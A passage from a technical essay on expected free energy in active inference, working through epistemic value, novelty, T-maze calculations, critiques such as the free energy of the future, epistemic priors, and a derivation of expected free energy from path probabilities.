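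The risk term in G therefore does more than represent goals. It also contains the entropy that favours varied observations, which minimizing ambiguity alone would not encourage. An agent in a pitch-dark room sees black whatever the state of the room, so its observations have no ambiguity but also carry no information. If it only had to minimize ambiguity, it could stay there.

When preferences are over states, the equivalence no longer holds. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, prove that risk over states plus ambiguity is only an upper bound on the version with observations. They also show that some preferences over observations contradict the likelihood. Suppose a sense reports which of two states the world is in and is correct 60% of the time, and an agent prefers to receive a report of the first state 80% of the time. Even if the world were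 always in the first state, that report would come only 60% of the time. Solving for the preferred distribution over states gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. The modeller must either choose preferences that avoid such conflicts or give up the link between the different versions of G.

### Noise and novelty

If a lamp flashes red or blue at random with equal probability, an agent can't predict the colour, and the overall entropy is 0.693 nats. Knowing the state of the world wouldn't help, so the entropy given the state is also 0.693 nats and the epistemic value is zero. Another lamp shows red if food is on the left and blue if it is on the right. An agent that has no idea where the food is can't predict this lamp's colour either, so the overall entropy is again 0.693 nats. But if the agent knew the state, it could predict the colour with certainty, so the entropy given the state is zero and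 the epistemic value is 0.693 nats.

An agent rewarded for surprise would watch the random lamp forever, whereas an agent that minimises expected free energy (G) ignores the lamp if its model already represents it as random. An agent new to the lamp might not know that it is random, and would have to learn this by watching.

What the newcomer has to learn is a parameter of its model, such as how often the lamp shows red or how reliably a cue points to food. Hidden states are the facts of the moment, like where the food is now, while parameters describe regularities that persist from one occasion to the next. When the agent is unsure of both, its score has another term. With θ for the parameters, *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) writes it in this form, leaving out the expected evidence bound:

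G = −(pragmatic value) − E_q[KL(q(s|o,π)‖q(s|π))] − E_q[KL(q(θ|o,s,π)‖q(θ))]

In the literature, salience is the information about hidden states and novelty is the information about parameters. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* describes novelty with the question "what would happen if I did that".

Novelty shrinks as the agent learns. Suppose the agent begins by treating every possible frequency of red flashes as equally likely. Its uncertainty about the next flash is 0.693 nats. If it knew the frequency, 0.5 nats would remain on average, so watching one flash has a novelty of 0.193 nats. After ten flashes, five of each colour, the novelty of another is 0.040 nats. After a hundred, evenly divided, it is 0.005. The next flash is still as hard to predict as the first, but the agent would learn almost nothing more about the frequency from it.

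An agent that minimises G isn't attracted to pure noise with a known distribution, but it can be attracted to an endless supply of detail to learn. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, analyse agents that must learn which observations go with which of a few abstract states. If one action leads to a huge number of distinguishable observations, each is new when it comes, so the agent keeps preferring that action to a better one. The paper proves this for environments with slightly more than twice as many underlying states as the agent has episodes.

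### How the agent chooses

In the standard version, where time moves in steps and there are finitely many states, actions and observations, an agent picks an action as follows:

1. It updates its belief about the current hidden state, using Bayes' rule or an approximation to it.
2. It lists the available plans up to some horizon.
3. For each plan, it uses its model of how actions change states to predict the hidden state at every future step.
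4. It uses the likelihood to turn those predictions into predicted observations.
5. It computes G for each plan, normally by adding up the scores of the separate steps.
6. It converts the scores into probabilities, draws a plan and carries out only the first action. Then it makes a new observation and starts again.

The conversion in the last step is a softmax:

P(π) = exp(−γ G(π)) / Σ exp(−γ G(π′))

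The sum in the denominator runs over all plans π′. The number γ is a precision, which *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) describes as controlling how reliably the agent takes the plan with the lowest G. When γ is very low, the agent chooses almost at random. This produces exploration separately from epistemic value, because random choices don't depend on what the agent could learn from them.

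Perception and planning use different quantities here. *Generalised free energy and active inference* describes the order of the steps in a simulated agent. The agent first minimises variational free energy to find beliefs about the hidden states at every step of each plan. It then uses these beliefs to predict outcomes, and only then computes the expected free energy it uses to choose between plans.

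Listing every plan soon becomes impractical as plans get longer. An agent with four actions has 16 plans of two steps but more than a million plans of ten. One way to reduce the computation needed to minimise G is to abandon a plan as soon as its score falls far behind the best. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) lists others, including tree searches that follow the agent's future beliefs as well as its actions, and dynamic programming, which reuses the scores of shorter plans.

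### One step in a T-maze

Most demonstrations of epistemic value use a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the junction, with a reward in either the left or the right arm, and a third branch contains a cue that shows which. Suppose both arms are equally likely to hold the reward. The arm with the reward yields +2 with probability 90% and −2 otherwise, and the other arm reverses these probabilities. The cue is always accurate and gives no reward. The agent looks one step ahead and considers three moves.

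The agent's preferences are the softmax of the payoffs. The sum of exp(2), exp(0) and exp(−2) is 8.52, whose logarithm is 2.14, so the log-preferences are −0.14 for a payoff of +2, −2.14 for 0 and −4.14 for −2. Either arm is equally likely to yield +2 or −2, so its average log-preference is −2.14. The cue always yields 0, so its log-preference is also −2.14. The agent therefore has no reason to choose one move over another based on preferences alone.

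The cue reveals which of two equally likely sides is correct, so its epistemic value is 0.693 nats. Choosing an arm is also informative, because a payoff of +2 suggests that the agent chose correctly. The payoff's entropy is 0.693 nats, but it would be −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats if the agent knew the correct side. The arm's epistemic value is the difference, 0.368 nats.

| Move | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | G | Probability of choice (γ = 1) |
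|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | −2.14 | 0.693 | 1.45 | 40.9% |
| Left arm | −2.14 | 0.368 | 1.77 | 29.5% |
| Right arm | −2.14 | 0.368 | 1.77 | 29.5% |

The cue has the best score, but with a precision γ of 1 the agent still enters one of the arms more than half the time. Raising γ to 10 makes it choose the cue 93% of the time. If the cue pointed left or right at random, it would have no epistemic value and a G of 2.14, worse than either arm.

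Splitting G into risk and ambiguity gives the same result. The agent predicts two equally likely outcomes whichever move it makes, so the risk is 2.14 − 0.693 = 1.45 in every case. The cue has no ambiguity and an arm has 0.325 nats of it. (Strictly, the two readings of the cue should count as separate outcomes in the softmax. That adds 0.11 to every score and leaves the comparison unchanged.)

Once the agent has seen the cue, it has no uncertainty about the side, so the epistemic value of every move is zero. The correct arm now has an expected payoff of 1.6 and a G of 0.54. Staying at the cue has a G of 2.14, and the wrong arm has a G of 3.74. With γ = 1, the agent goes to the correct arm 80% of the time.

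The one-step agent visited the cue because G includes the value of the information itself. It wasn't trying to find the reward, since the calculation contains nothing about what it would do next. For a longer plan, G can also include the reward that the information makes available, which is a separate reason to visit the cue.

With longer plans, the agent can also count the same information twice. Van Oostrum and colleagues work through a similar maze with two moves, where the most probable of the 16 plans is to go to the cue and stay there. This plan is about four times as likely as staying at the junction throughout, which has the same expected reward. A factor of four corresponds to 1.386 nats, or 0.693 for each look at the cue, even though the agent would learn nothing from the second look. The error arises because the steps are scored separately and their scores added, without accounting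 for what the agent will already have learned. It does no harm in this example, because the agent plans again after seeing the cue and then prefers the correct arm.

### Three agents in the maze

In *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) simulated three agents in a T-maze to see what each part of G contributes. One minimised expected free energy, one maximised only expected utility, and one maximised only expected information gain. Each agent was a mouse looking for cheese. It could move twice and couldn't leave an arm once it had entered. The arms were 98% reliable, and the log-preferences before normalisation were +6 for finding the cheese, −6 for missing it and 0 for anything else.

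Over 50 trials, the agent that minimised expected free energy always visited the cue and then went to the arm with the cheese. The agent that sought only information also visited the cue first, but then stayed there or went back to the junction, because it had nothing more to learn and its objective gave no weight to the cheese. The agent that maximised utility was as likely to wait at the junction as to visit the cue. When it visited the cue, it used what it saw to choose the correct arm, but otherwise it had to guess.

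The utility-maximising agent in the simulation is indifferent to the cue because it evaluates fixed sequences of moves, and "cue, then left" does no better on average than "wait, then left". An agent that could plan to go wherever the cue pointed would value the cue because it would help find the cheese. The simulation therefore doesn't support Sajid and colleagues' general conclusion that agents that maximise expected utility fail to seek out informative cues and so behave sub-optimally.

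Sajid and colleagues gave 5 points for reaching the cheese by way of the cue, 10 for going straight to it and −10 for missing it, though the points did not influence the agents. The agent that minimised expected free energy scored highest. But the cheese was in the same arm in 46 of the 50 trials, so a mouse that always went straight to that arm would have scored about 420 points, against about 250 for one that always checked the cue. None of the agents could learn where the cheese usually was, because Sajid and colleagues had switched off learning between trials. In a simulation with learning, reported in *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, the agent stops visiting the cue after enough trials have removed its uncertainty about where the reward is.

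The simulations show that the two parts of G produce recognisably different behaviour, and that an agent with both can look first and then act on what it sees. They don't show that an agent needs a reward for information to behave this way.

### Whether this replaces an exploration bonus

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, designers often make an agent explore by adding randomness to its actions or a bonus to its reward. Advocates of active inference say their approach needs neither. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* describes information gain as "an intrinsic objective" of the theory. Sajid and colleagues write of the "natural emergence" of information-seeking and contrast it with the engineered kind, which they say tries to maximise the agent's surprise.

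That contrast holds for bonuses that reward prediction error, which can make pure noise attractive, but not for all bonuses. Some reinforcement learning methods add a bonus for expected information gain, and Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that these are close to active inference. If an agent's reward is the log-preference of its outcomes and its bonus is the expected information gain with a weight of 1, the total is −G.

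Active inference has no separate number for the value of information, so the scale of the preferences determines how much information counts relative to payoff. In the T-maze, the agent would give up 0.325 units of payoff to see the cue instead of entering an arm, because that is the difference in epistemic value. If the same prizes are expressed in units ten times as large, they become +0.2 and −0.2, but the agent will still give up 0.325 units, which is more than the prize itself. Kandemir and Çelikok observe that the core theory doesn't specify how many units of reward a nat is worth.

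In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) concede the point and ask how much the scale matters in practice. Their agent learned a model of its environment from scratch in four control problems with sparse rewards, such as swinging a pendulum upright. One scale worked for all four. On the three problems where they varied it, the agent succeeded in every run with any scale from that value down to a tenth of it. When they added an exploration bonus to PETS, a standard planning method, the best weight for the bonus changed from problem to problem. Without its epistemic terms, their agent failed to reach the goal in its tenth episode on three of the four problems, although an agent acting at random did reach it. This is good evidence that the preference scale can be easier to set than the weight of a bonus, though it still has to be chosen.

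Information gain may also shrink too quickly to guide exploration. In the lamp example, after a hundred flashes the agent's estimate of the frequency of red is uncertain by about five percentage points, and the novelty of another flash is 0.005 nats. After ten thousand flashes, the uncertainty has fallen tenfold and the novelty a hundredfold. An agent can therefore stop exploring an action before its estimate of that action's value is accurate enough to rely on. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that in some environments with a fixed reward, this keeps the agent from taking the best action, so its losses grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Using the square root of novelty, suitably scaled, prevents this, but that is the kind of calibrated exploration term the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

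Friston and colleagues presented the 2015 scheme as a resolution of the dilemma between exploring and exploiting. In their account, an agent gathers information until there is none left to gain and then pursues its preferences. But adding the value of information to the value of payoff doesn't guarantee that order. If the T-maze agent begins 80% sure that the reward is on the left, the cue still offers 0.500 nats of information, but the left arm has a lower G than the cue (0.93 against 1.64), so the agent's best move is to go straight to the arm. That is often sensible, but it means the agent is trading information against payoff, and the scale of its preferences determines how much weight payoff gets.

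Ortega and Braun (2015) argue in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, a commentary on the original proposal, that information terms like those in G count as exploration bonuses only under certain conditions. One can also interpret them as a penalty on information processing for an agent with limited resources. An agent that minimises G necessarily values information, but a modeller can choose a different objective unless the free energy principle requires this one.

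## Does minimising free energy imply seeking information?

Friston and colleagues argued in 2015 that the free energy principle does require agents to minimise expected free energy, using a reductio ad absurdum. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, a critique from 2020, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley reconstruct the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Every state of an organism changes so as to minimise free energy, including the states that determine which plan it follows.
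2. An agent that chooses between plans has prior beliefs about which plan it will follow, and those beliefs drive its choice.
3. Suppose it didn't believe that it would follow plans that minimise its free energy in the future. It would then choose other plans, and so would not be an agent that minimises free energy, which contradicts step 1.
4. It must therefore believe that it will choose the plans with the lowest future free energy. Since it doesn't know its future observations, it has to average over them, and the result is expected free energy, G.

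The argument applies only to agents that choose between plans, which excludes most things that persist. Even for agents that plan, the last step is incomplete, because "free energy in the future" is undefined until someone specifies which belief to score and how to average over observations. Several formulas could be called by that name, and they differ in how they treat information.

### The free energy of the future

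Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley set two requirements for a future version of free energy. It should compare the agent's model with the belief the agent will hold after an observation, so that minimising it makes that belief more accurate. It should also be an upper bound on the surprisal of future observations, because low surprisal is what the principle is about. The quantity they propose, the free energy of the future (FEF), keeps the terms of variational free energy and averages them over the observations the agent predicts. Here it is beside G:

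FEF(π) = E_q[ln q(s|o,π) − ln p̃(o,s)]

G(π) = E_q[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o,s)]

Both contain the biased model p̃ and differ only in the belief about the hidden state s. FEF uses the belief the agent would hold after observing o, as variational free energy does, while G uses its forecast from before the observation. Subtracting one line from the other gives

G = FEF − E_q[ln q(s|o,π) − ln q(s|π)] = FEF − epistemic value

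So the reward for information comes from using the forecast where ordinary free energy would use the later belief. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley conclude that epistemic value is "present by construction" and doesn't follow from variational inference.

They also argue that FEF discourages exploration. If the biased model factors into a biased likelihood p̃(o|s) and the agent's forecast q(s|π), then

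FEF = −E_q[ln p̃(o|s)] + epistemic value

In the usual short form of G, by contrast, epistemic value has a minus sign. Because an agent minimises both quantities, G rewards information and FEF appears to penalise it. The penalty is the future counterpart of complexity, the part of variational free energy that increases as an agent's beliefs move away from the prior. Schwöbel, Kiebel and Marković had already proposed an equivalent quantity in 2018, called "predicted free energy", so FEF wasn't invented merely to undermine the original argument.

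### Both quantities in the T-maze

The two formulas split the biased model in different ways, so the contrast in their signs is less clear-cut than it looks. A fair comparison would use the same biased model for both.

In the one-step T-maze from the previous section, the agent can look at a cue or enter one of two arms. The scores in that section came from a linked model, p̃(o,s) = p*(o) q(s|o,π), which combines preferences over observations with the agent's ordinary beliefs about what each observation indicates. An unlinked model, p̃(o,s) = p*(o) q(s|π), treats the preferred observations as unrelated to the hidden state. The table also includes a cue that points left or right at random.

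| Move | Epistemic value | FEF, linked | G, linked | FEF, unlinked | G, unlinked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 0.693 | 2.14 | 1.45 | 2.84 | 2.14 |
| Either arm | 0.368 | 2.14 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 2.14 |
| Random cue | 0 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.14 |

G is lower than FEF by the epistemic value in every row, but the effect of information on each quantity depends on the model. Under the linked model, gaining information lowers G and leaves FEF unchanged. Under the unlinked model, it leaves G unchanged and raises FEF.

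An appendix to *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* derives the related result that, when the agent's beliefs are exact, FEF reduces to the expected surprisal of its observations under its preferences. The paper's main claim, that the natural extension of free energy "actively discourages" exploration, therefore holds for only some biased models. This weaker claim still defeats the reductio, because one can extend free energy into the future, keep its form, and get no reward for information.

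### Upper and lower bounds

FEF also has a better claim than G to stand in for surprisal. With preferences over observations, and allowing for errors in the agent's beliefs,

FEF = expected surprisal + expected error in belief

G = expected surprisal + expected error in belief − epistemic value

The error can't be negative, so FEF is never below the expected surprisal, and minimising FEF limits how high the expected surprisal can be. G is below the expected surprisal whenever the agent's expected information gain exceeds the error in its beliefs. With exact beliefs, G is always a lower bound. Minimising a lower bound doesn't limit the expected surprisal, which can rise while G falls.

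This can happen in the T-maze. Suppose looking at the cue reduces the payoff by 0.2 units. Looking at the cue then has an expected surprisal of 2.32 nats, compared with 2.12 for entering an arm, so an agent that minimised expected surprisal on this move would enter an arm. But G is 1.63 for the cue and 1.75 for an arm, so an agent that minimises G looks at the cue, despite its higher expected surprisal.

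One can reply that the agent makes up for this later, once it knows where the reward is. Epistemic value also shrinks as the agent learns, which brings G back towards the expected surprisal. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley accept this as a practical defence. They point out that researchers defend exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning in the same way, without claiming to have derived the bonus from a deeper principle.

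They also examine attempts to derive G directly as an upper bound on surprisal. One derivation gets the right expression but averages it as if observations and hidden states were independent, in which case the agent would learn nothing from observations. Others assume that the agent's belief after an observation equals its forecast. That assumption turns FEF into G, but it also reduces the information gain to zero, and that is the term the derivations were meant to explain.

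### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley wanted to keep the information term and give it a clearer origin. Their substitute starts from the idea that an agent should make the future it predicts match the future it wants. The free energy of the expected future (FEEF) is the divergence between the two:

FEEF(π) = KL(q(o,s|π)‖p̃(o,s))

The agent needs an accurate model to make the prediction and a biased copy to represent what it wants. With the linked model, the divergence splits into

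FEEF = E_q[KL(p(o|s)‖p*(o))] − epistemic value

FEEF has the same information term as G. Unlike G, it turns into ordinary free energy with a biased model once the agent knows the observation, so one quantity can serve for both perception and planning. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley suggest that one could therefore argue that the free energy principle mandates FEEF.

They also state that agents minimising FEEF will explore exactly as agents minimising G do, because the information terms are identical. That doesn't follow, because FEEF's other term also affects exploration by favouring noisy observations. G is the sum of risk and ambiguity, and FEEF is G minus ambiguity, so FEEF equals the risk.

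In the T-maze, FEEF is 1.45 for the cue, either arm and the random cue, because any information a move loses is offset by added noise. With exact beliefs and the linked model, FEEF therefore amounts to KL control over observations. The agent tries to match its predicted observations to its preferred ones and has no reason to prefer an informative cue to a random one. The paper mentions the extra entropy but describes it as another exploratory drive.

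Millidge later built on this distinction in his thesis, where he sorted objectives for action into "evidence" and "divergence" objectives and used the division to relate the exploration terms in active inference and reinforcement learning. The T-maze figures suggest that starting from a divergence isn't enough to produce a preference for information. What the agent's predictions are supposed to match also matters.

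Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley acknowledge limits to their 2020 analysis. It scores each time step separately, but optimal exploration probably requires modelling how information gained at one step helps at later ones. It also works in discrete time, while the free energy principle was originally a theory of continuous processes, where other connections might exist. Millidge and colleagues don't object to using G, and they leave open which quantity, if any, the principle requires.

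### Putting the information term into the model

Another response to the gap is to leave free energy as it is and change the generative model, as Bert de Vries, Wouter Nuijten and colleagues did in 2025 in the first version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. An earlier proposal had subtracted an information term from free energy whenever the agent reasoned about the future. De Vries and colleagues found this unsatisfying because the agent then needed separate cost functions for perception and planning, while under the free energy principle a single quantity governs both.

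Their agent has a generative model p(o,s,θ,π) of its future observations, hidden states, model parameters and plans. They multiply it by preferences over states, p*(s), and by three further factors called epistemic priors. In the revised version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, which Nuijten, Thijs van de Laar and de Vries published in 2026, these are as follows (∝ means "proportional to"):

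- e(π) ∝ exp(H[q(s|π)]) favours plans that leave many future states open.
- e(s) ∝ exp(−E_q(θ|s)[H[q(o|s,θ)]]) favours states in which the agent can predict its observations well.
- e(o,s) ∝ exp(KL(q(θ|o,s)‖q(θ|s))) favours observations that would teach the agent something about its parameters.

Free energy contains minus the logarithm of everything in the model. Taking the logarithm of an epistemic prior brings down its exponent, so whatever the modeller writes in the exponent becomes a reward:

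F = E_q[ln q(o,s,θ,π) − ln p(o,s,θ,π)] − E_q[ln p*(s)] − E_q[ln e(π) + ln e(s) + ln e(o,s)]

The entropy from e(π) combines with the preferences to give risk. The prior e(s) contributes ambiguity, and e(o,s) contributes novelty with a minus sign. Together these make up expected free energy, so that

F = E_q(π)[G(π)] + KL(q(o,s,θ,π)‖p(o,s,θ,π)) + constant

The KL term is a complexity penalty on beliefs that depart from the original model. De Vries and colleagues connect it to limited computing resources, since an agent that has to approximate its beliefs can't always reduce the term to zero.

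The effect is easy to calculate in the T-maze that Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries used for their tests. The side with the reward is a parameter, the cue reveals it, and observations everywhere else are as random as coin flips. Reading the cue yields 0.693 nats about the parameter, so e(o,s) doubles the weight of being at the cue. Everywhere else, e(s) halves the weight because the observations are noise. The augmented model therefore favours the cue over any other location by a factor of four, before the agent's preferences are included. In active inference terms, the agent goes to the cue because it expects to be somewhere informative.

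### Testing the epistemic priors

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries compared three agents that all minimise a free energy. The first has the epistemic priors. The second has only the preferences, which makes it a KL control agent. Such an agent tends to be over-optimistic because it plans by working out what would have happened if it had reached the goal, and so tends to assume that chance events will go its way. The third has the preferences and a planning correction that Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues introduced in 2024 to remove this optimism, but it has no reward for information.

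They also tested two established ways of minimising G. Standard planning scores fixed sequences of actions, while sophisticated inference searches a tree of possible future beliefs, so later actions can depend on what happens.

In the T-maze, the agent moves between adjacent locations and has four steps to find the reward. The Reactivity Maze adds chance. It has two possible goals, one of them correct, and a "reactivity" dial. The agent gets the full reward of 1 only if it ends at the correct goal with the dial at its maximum, and it loses 1 if it ends at a wrong location at that setting. Turning the dial down makes the agent's moves more likely to put it in a safe state worth 0.33. A cue reveals the correct goal, but visiting it takes a step, and the agent's model makes that action slightly less probable from the start. In MiniGrid DoorKey, a standard test, the agent sees only the nine squares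 around it and has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

| Agent | T-maze: success | T-maze: cue visits | Reactivity Maze: mean reward | Reactivity Maze: cue visits | DoorKey: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 89% |
| KL control | 48% | 0% | 0.33 | 0% | 4% |
| Planning correction | 52% | 0% | 0.18 | 0% | 89% |
| G, fixed plans | 100% | 100% | 0.56 | 66% | not possible |
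| G, sophisticated inference | 100% | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | not possible |

The mazes had 200 episodes each, and DoorKey had 100. In both mazes, the agents without a reward for information never visited the cue. In the Reactivity Maze, the standard planner skipped the cue in a third of episodes because it scored fixed plans and so couldn't take into account that it would be able to respond to events.

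These results establish that the epistemic priors have the effects their formulas imply. They are weaker evidence that an agent needs such priors to look for information. In both mazes, the agents could make a planned action depend on where they would be, but not on what the cue would have shown them. As with the utility-maximising mouse described earlier, this meant their plans could not account for the cue's practical value. In the T-maze, using the cue raises the chance of reward from 50% to 100%.

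In DoorKey, by contrast, the planning correction did as well as the epistemic priors without any reward for information. Both raised success from 4% to 89%, and the planning correction needed fewer steps on average, 27 against 31. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries explain that an agent in DoorKey sees the key and the door as it moves around, so it doesn't have to make a special trip to learn anything. They value the test because it shows that the method can run on a problem with too many states for the two established methods to enumerate.

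That result also affects how to read the earlier experiments in *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2025), which used KL control as the only baseline for agents with epistemic priors. On a grid where the shortest route crossed hazardous squares, the agent with the priors earned a mean reward of 1.00 and the KL control agent 0.22. The difference came from avoiding the hazards, so it may owe more to correcting optimism than to seeking information. On a smaller version of DoorKey, the rewards were 0.92 and 0.82, and the agent with the priors first saw the key after an average of 1.28 steps, compared with 2.0 for the KL control agent. The earlier sighting is better evidence of a search for information, but without a comparison agent that had the planning correction, it is hard to say how much of the gain in reward came from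 that search.

*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the information term itself drives exploration. Its agents must learn how their observations relate to their surroundings. In one maze, the short route runs through fog, where different locations look alike, while a longer route lets the agent identify every location. Over 100 episodes, the full agent reached the goal about 96 times, and an agent with only the planning correction reached it about 81 times.

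When Waldeck removed the reward for novelty but kept the penalty for ambiguity, the agent never reached the goal. It spent all 500 episodes, across five runs, bumping into the wall beside its starting point. Every unvisited square looked maximally ambiguous to it, and it had no reward for learning more, so it in effect shut itself in a dark room. Waldeck says the full agent has an advantage only if exploring is survivable, the unknown area is small enough for the novelty to run out, and knowing more changes the best route.

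To keep calculations manageable, programmers often treat beliefs about parameters as independent of the states and observations that an agent imagines. Under that approximation, no imagined observation can change the agent's beliefs about its parameters, so the novelty term is exactly zero. Waldeck had to design a different approximation to keep the novelty term. Two agents with the same epistemic priors can therefore differ in whether they are curious about how their world works, because they approximate their beliefs differently.

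### Consistency without necessity

De Vries and colleagues present their theorem as strengthening the link between active inference and the free energy principle, and there is a good case for this. The 2020 objection was that planning by G requires a different quantity from the one that governs perception. With epistemic priors, an agent can perceive, learn and plan by minimising variational free energy, and it will still seek information. Programmers can also apply existing approximate inference methods to planning, as the DoorKey test shows.

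But the theorem doesn't show that an agent which minimises free energy must seek information, which is what the reductio was supposed to show. The KL control agent in the T-maze also minimises a variational free energy, and it never looks at the cue. The difference between it and the curious agent is the epistemic priors. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* states that these priors are "not chosen to encode intuitive a priori preferences" but constructed so that free energy splits into G and complexity.

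These priors are also unusual because they depend on q, the belief that inference is meant to find, whereas a prior normally represents what an agent believes before inference. The agent has to search for a belief that is optimal given the priors which that same belief generates. This search converged reliably in the 2026 tests, but the message-passing method from 2025 is not guaranteed to converge. Waldeck also notes that G is not the variational free energy of any fixed model, because it contains the agent's own beliefs. The proof that free energy is an upper bound on surprisal assumes a fixed model. If the model changes with the belief, low free energy no longer guarantees low surprisal under any one set of expectations.

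Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, prove that putting epistemic priors into the model is exactly equivalent to adding certain entropy terms to the free energy of a model without them. Adding no terms gives KL control. Adding only the planning correction gives an agent that maximises expected reward. Planning properly by G requires both that correction and the terms that come from the epistemic priors. On this account, what is specific to active inference is the choice of terms, and a modeller can write the reward for information into either the objective or the model.

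The construction would work equally well for an agent that avoids information. If we replace e(o,s) with its inverse, exp(−KL(q(θ|o,s)‖q(θ|s))), the agent will expect to avoid observations that are informative about its parameters, and it will minimise its free energy just as well as the curious agent does. Ruling out such an agent requires a reason why things that persist should have the curious agent's priors instead, and some researchers have looked for that reason in physics.

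## The derivation from physics and the systems it covers

The derivation starts from a system that acts on its surroundings and from the probability of each thing it might do. The next step is to show that the surprisal of an action equals its expected free energy. The derivation doesn't assume that the system has a brain, pursues a goal or is alive. If it succeeds, anything that senses, acts and is large enough for molecular noise to average out will behave as if it sought information. That makes it the most general argument for universal curiosity.

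### Particles and their kinds

Earlier versions of the free energy principle assumed a steady state and used the probabilities of states. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption and uses the probabilities of paths, where a path is the whole course of a system's states over some period. It sorts the states into four groups by which states affect which others.

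| States | What affects them directly | Example in a single cell |
|---|---|---|
| External | External, sensory and active states | The surroundings |
| Sensory | External, sensory and active states | The cell membrane |
| Active | Sensory, active and internal states | Filaments beneath the membrane |
| Internal | Sensory, active and internal states | The cell's interior |

Internal and external states affect each other only through the sensory and active states between them, which form the blanket. The blanket and the internal states together make up a "particle", which can be anything from a molecule to a person. Each path of the blanket determines a most probable internal path and a probability distribution over external paths. Friston and colleagues can therefore read the internal path as encoding a belief about the external one, as long as different blanket paths lead to different internal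 paths.

They then distinguish several kinds of particle:

- An active particle has active states. An inert particle has none, so its interior can't affect anything outside.
- A conservative particle is an active particle whose own states are free of random fluctuations, so that it responds to its surroundings deterministically. Friston and colleagues suggest that all macroscopic things may be conservative, because their fluctuations average out.
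- A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states don't directly affect its internal states. It can register its own actions only through their effects on its senses, so its internal states encode beliefs about what it is doing as well as about the world.

The result about expected free energy applies to conservative particles, whether or not they are strange. Friston and colleagues compare these particles' behaviour to a thermostat's, so the result covers more than animals or things that plan.

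### From the probability of an action to expected free energy

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter derivation that needs neither a Markov blanket nor beliefs inside the agent. It divides the world into external states s, the agent's observations o and the states the agent controls, a. Each letter stands for a whole path over time, and the probability P(s,o,a) describes how often the agent and its surroundings follow those paths together.

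Their main assumption is that the agent is precise, meaning that the external path determines its observations and actions. The external path includes the effects of the agent's actions, so it can determine an action without causing it, just as footprints show which route someone walked.

The derivation below takes four lines. Every term is also conditional on the agent's past, but I omit this from the notation. E is the average over external paths and observations, given the action a.

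1. −ln P(a) = E[−ln P(a)]. The surprisal of a doesn't depend on s or o, so averaging over them leaves it unchanged.
2. −ln P(a) = E[ln P(s,o|a) − ln P(s,o,a)]. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(s,o,a) = P(s,o|a) P(a).
3. −ln P(a) = E[ln P(s|a) − ln P(s,o)] + E[ln P(o|s,a) − ln P(a|s,o)]. This splits each of the two probabilities into factors and regroups them.
4. −ln P(a) = E[ln P(s|a) − ln P(s,o)]. Determinism enters here. Once s is known, o and a are certain, so P(o|s,a) and P(a|s,o) both equal 1 and their logarithms vanish.

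The right-hand side has the form of expected free energy, G(π) = E_q[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o,s)]. Here P(s|a) replaces the agent's forecast, q(s|π), and P(s,o) replaces p̃(o,s), the biased model that contains the agent's preferences.

The proof covers systems with a countable number of possible paths, and Da Costa and colleagues expect it to extend to other systems. Friston and colleagues treat continuous paths by letting the noise in the particle shrink to zero. The same two leftover terms then approach a common constant and cancel.

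There is also a quicker way to see why the identity holds. Each external path s leads a precise agent to exactly one action. Learning that the agent did a therefore rules out every path that leads to a different action and multiplies the probability of each remaining path by 1/P(a), so ln P(s|a) − ln P(s) equals −ln P(a) for each of them. Including the observation o doesn't change this result, because s already determines o.

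### Preferences as a record of behaviour

In the T-maze, the modeller chose the agent's preferences. In the derivation from physics, nobody chooses them. The distribution in their place is

P(s,o) = Σ P(a) P(s,o|a)

where the sum runs over all the agent's possible actions. It is the average of what happens under each action, weighted by how often the agent takes that action. Friston and colleagues write that this distribution "encodes preferences" because it plays the part of the prior over what the particle will sense.

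Calling it a preference is an interpretation that the dark-room debate gives us reason to resist. Sims answered the lottery example by saying that deeper expectations can outweigh the record of a person's life. The derivation doesn't allow this answer, because it defines preferences as that record. An agent that deterministically stays in a dark room forever also satisfies the identity, since its probability of staying is 1 and the expected free energy of staying is 0.

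The average also contains P(a), the quantity that expected free energy was supposed to explain. If the agent acted differently, its "preferences" would change too, and the identity would still hold.

If the derivation applies to a simulated agent, then P(a) = exp(−G(a)), so the values of exp(−G) must add up to 1 over all possible actions. For the one-step T-maze agent, where G is 1.45 for the cue and 1.77 for each arm, they add up to 0.58. The softmax rescales them into probabilities, but this is necessary only because the modeller chose the preferences instead of taking them from the agent's average behaviour. The derivation therefore doesn't explain why that agent should choose by G.

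### A device that watches a coin

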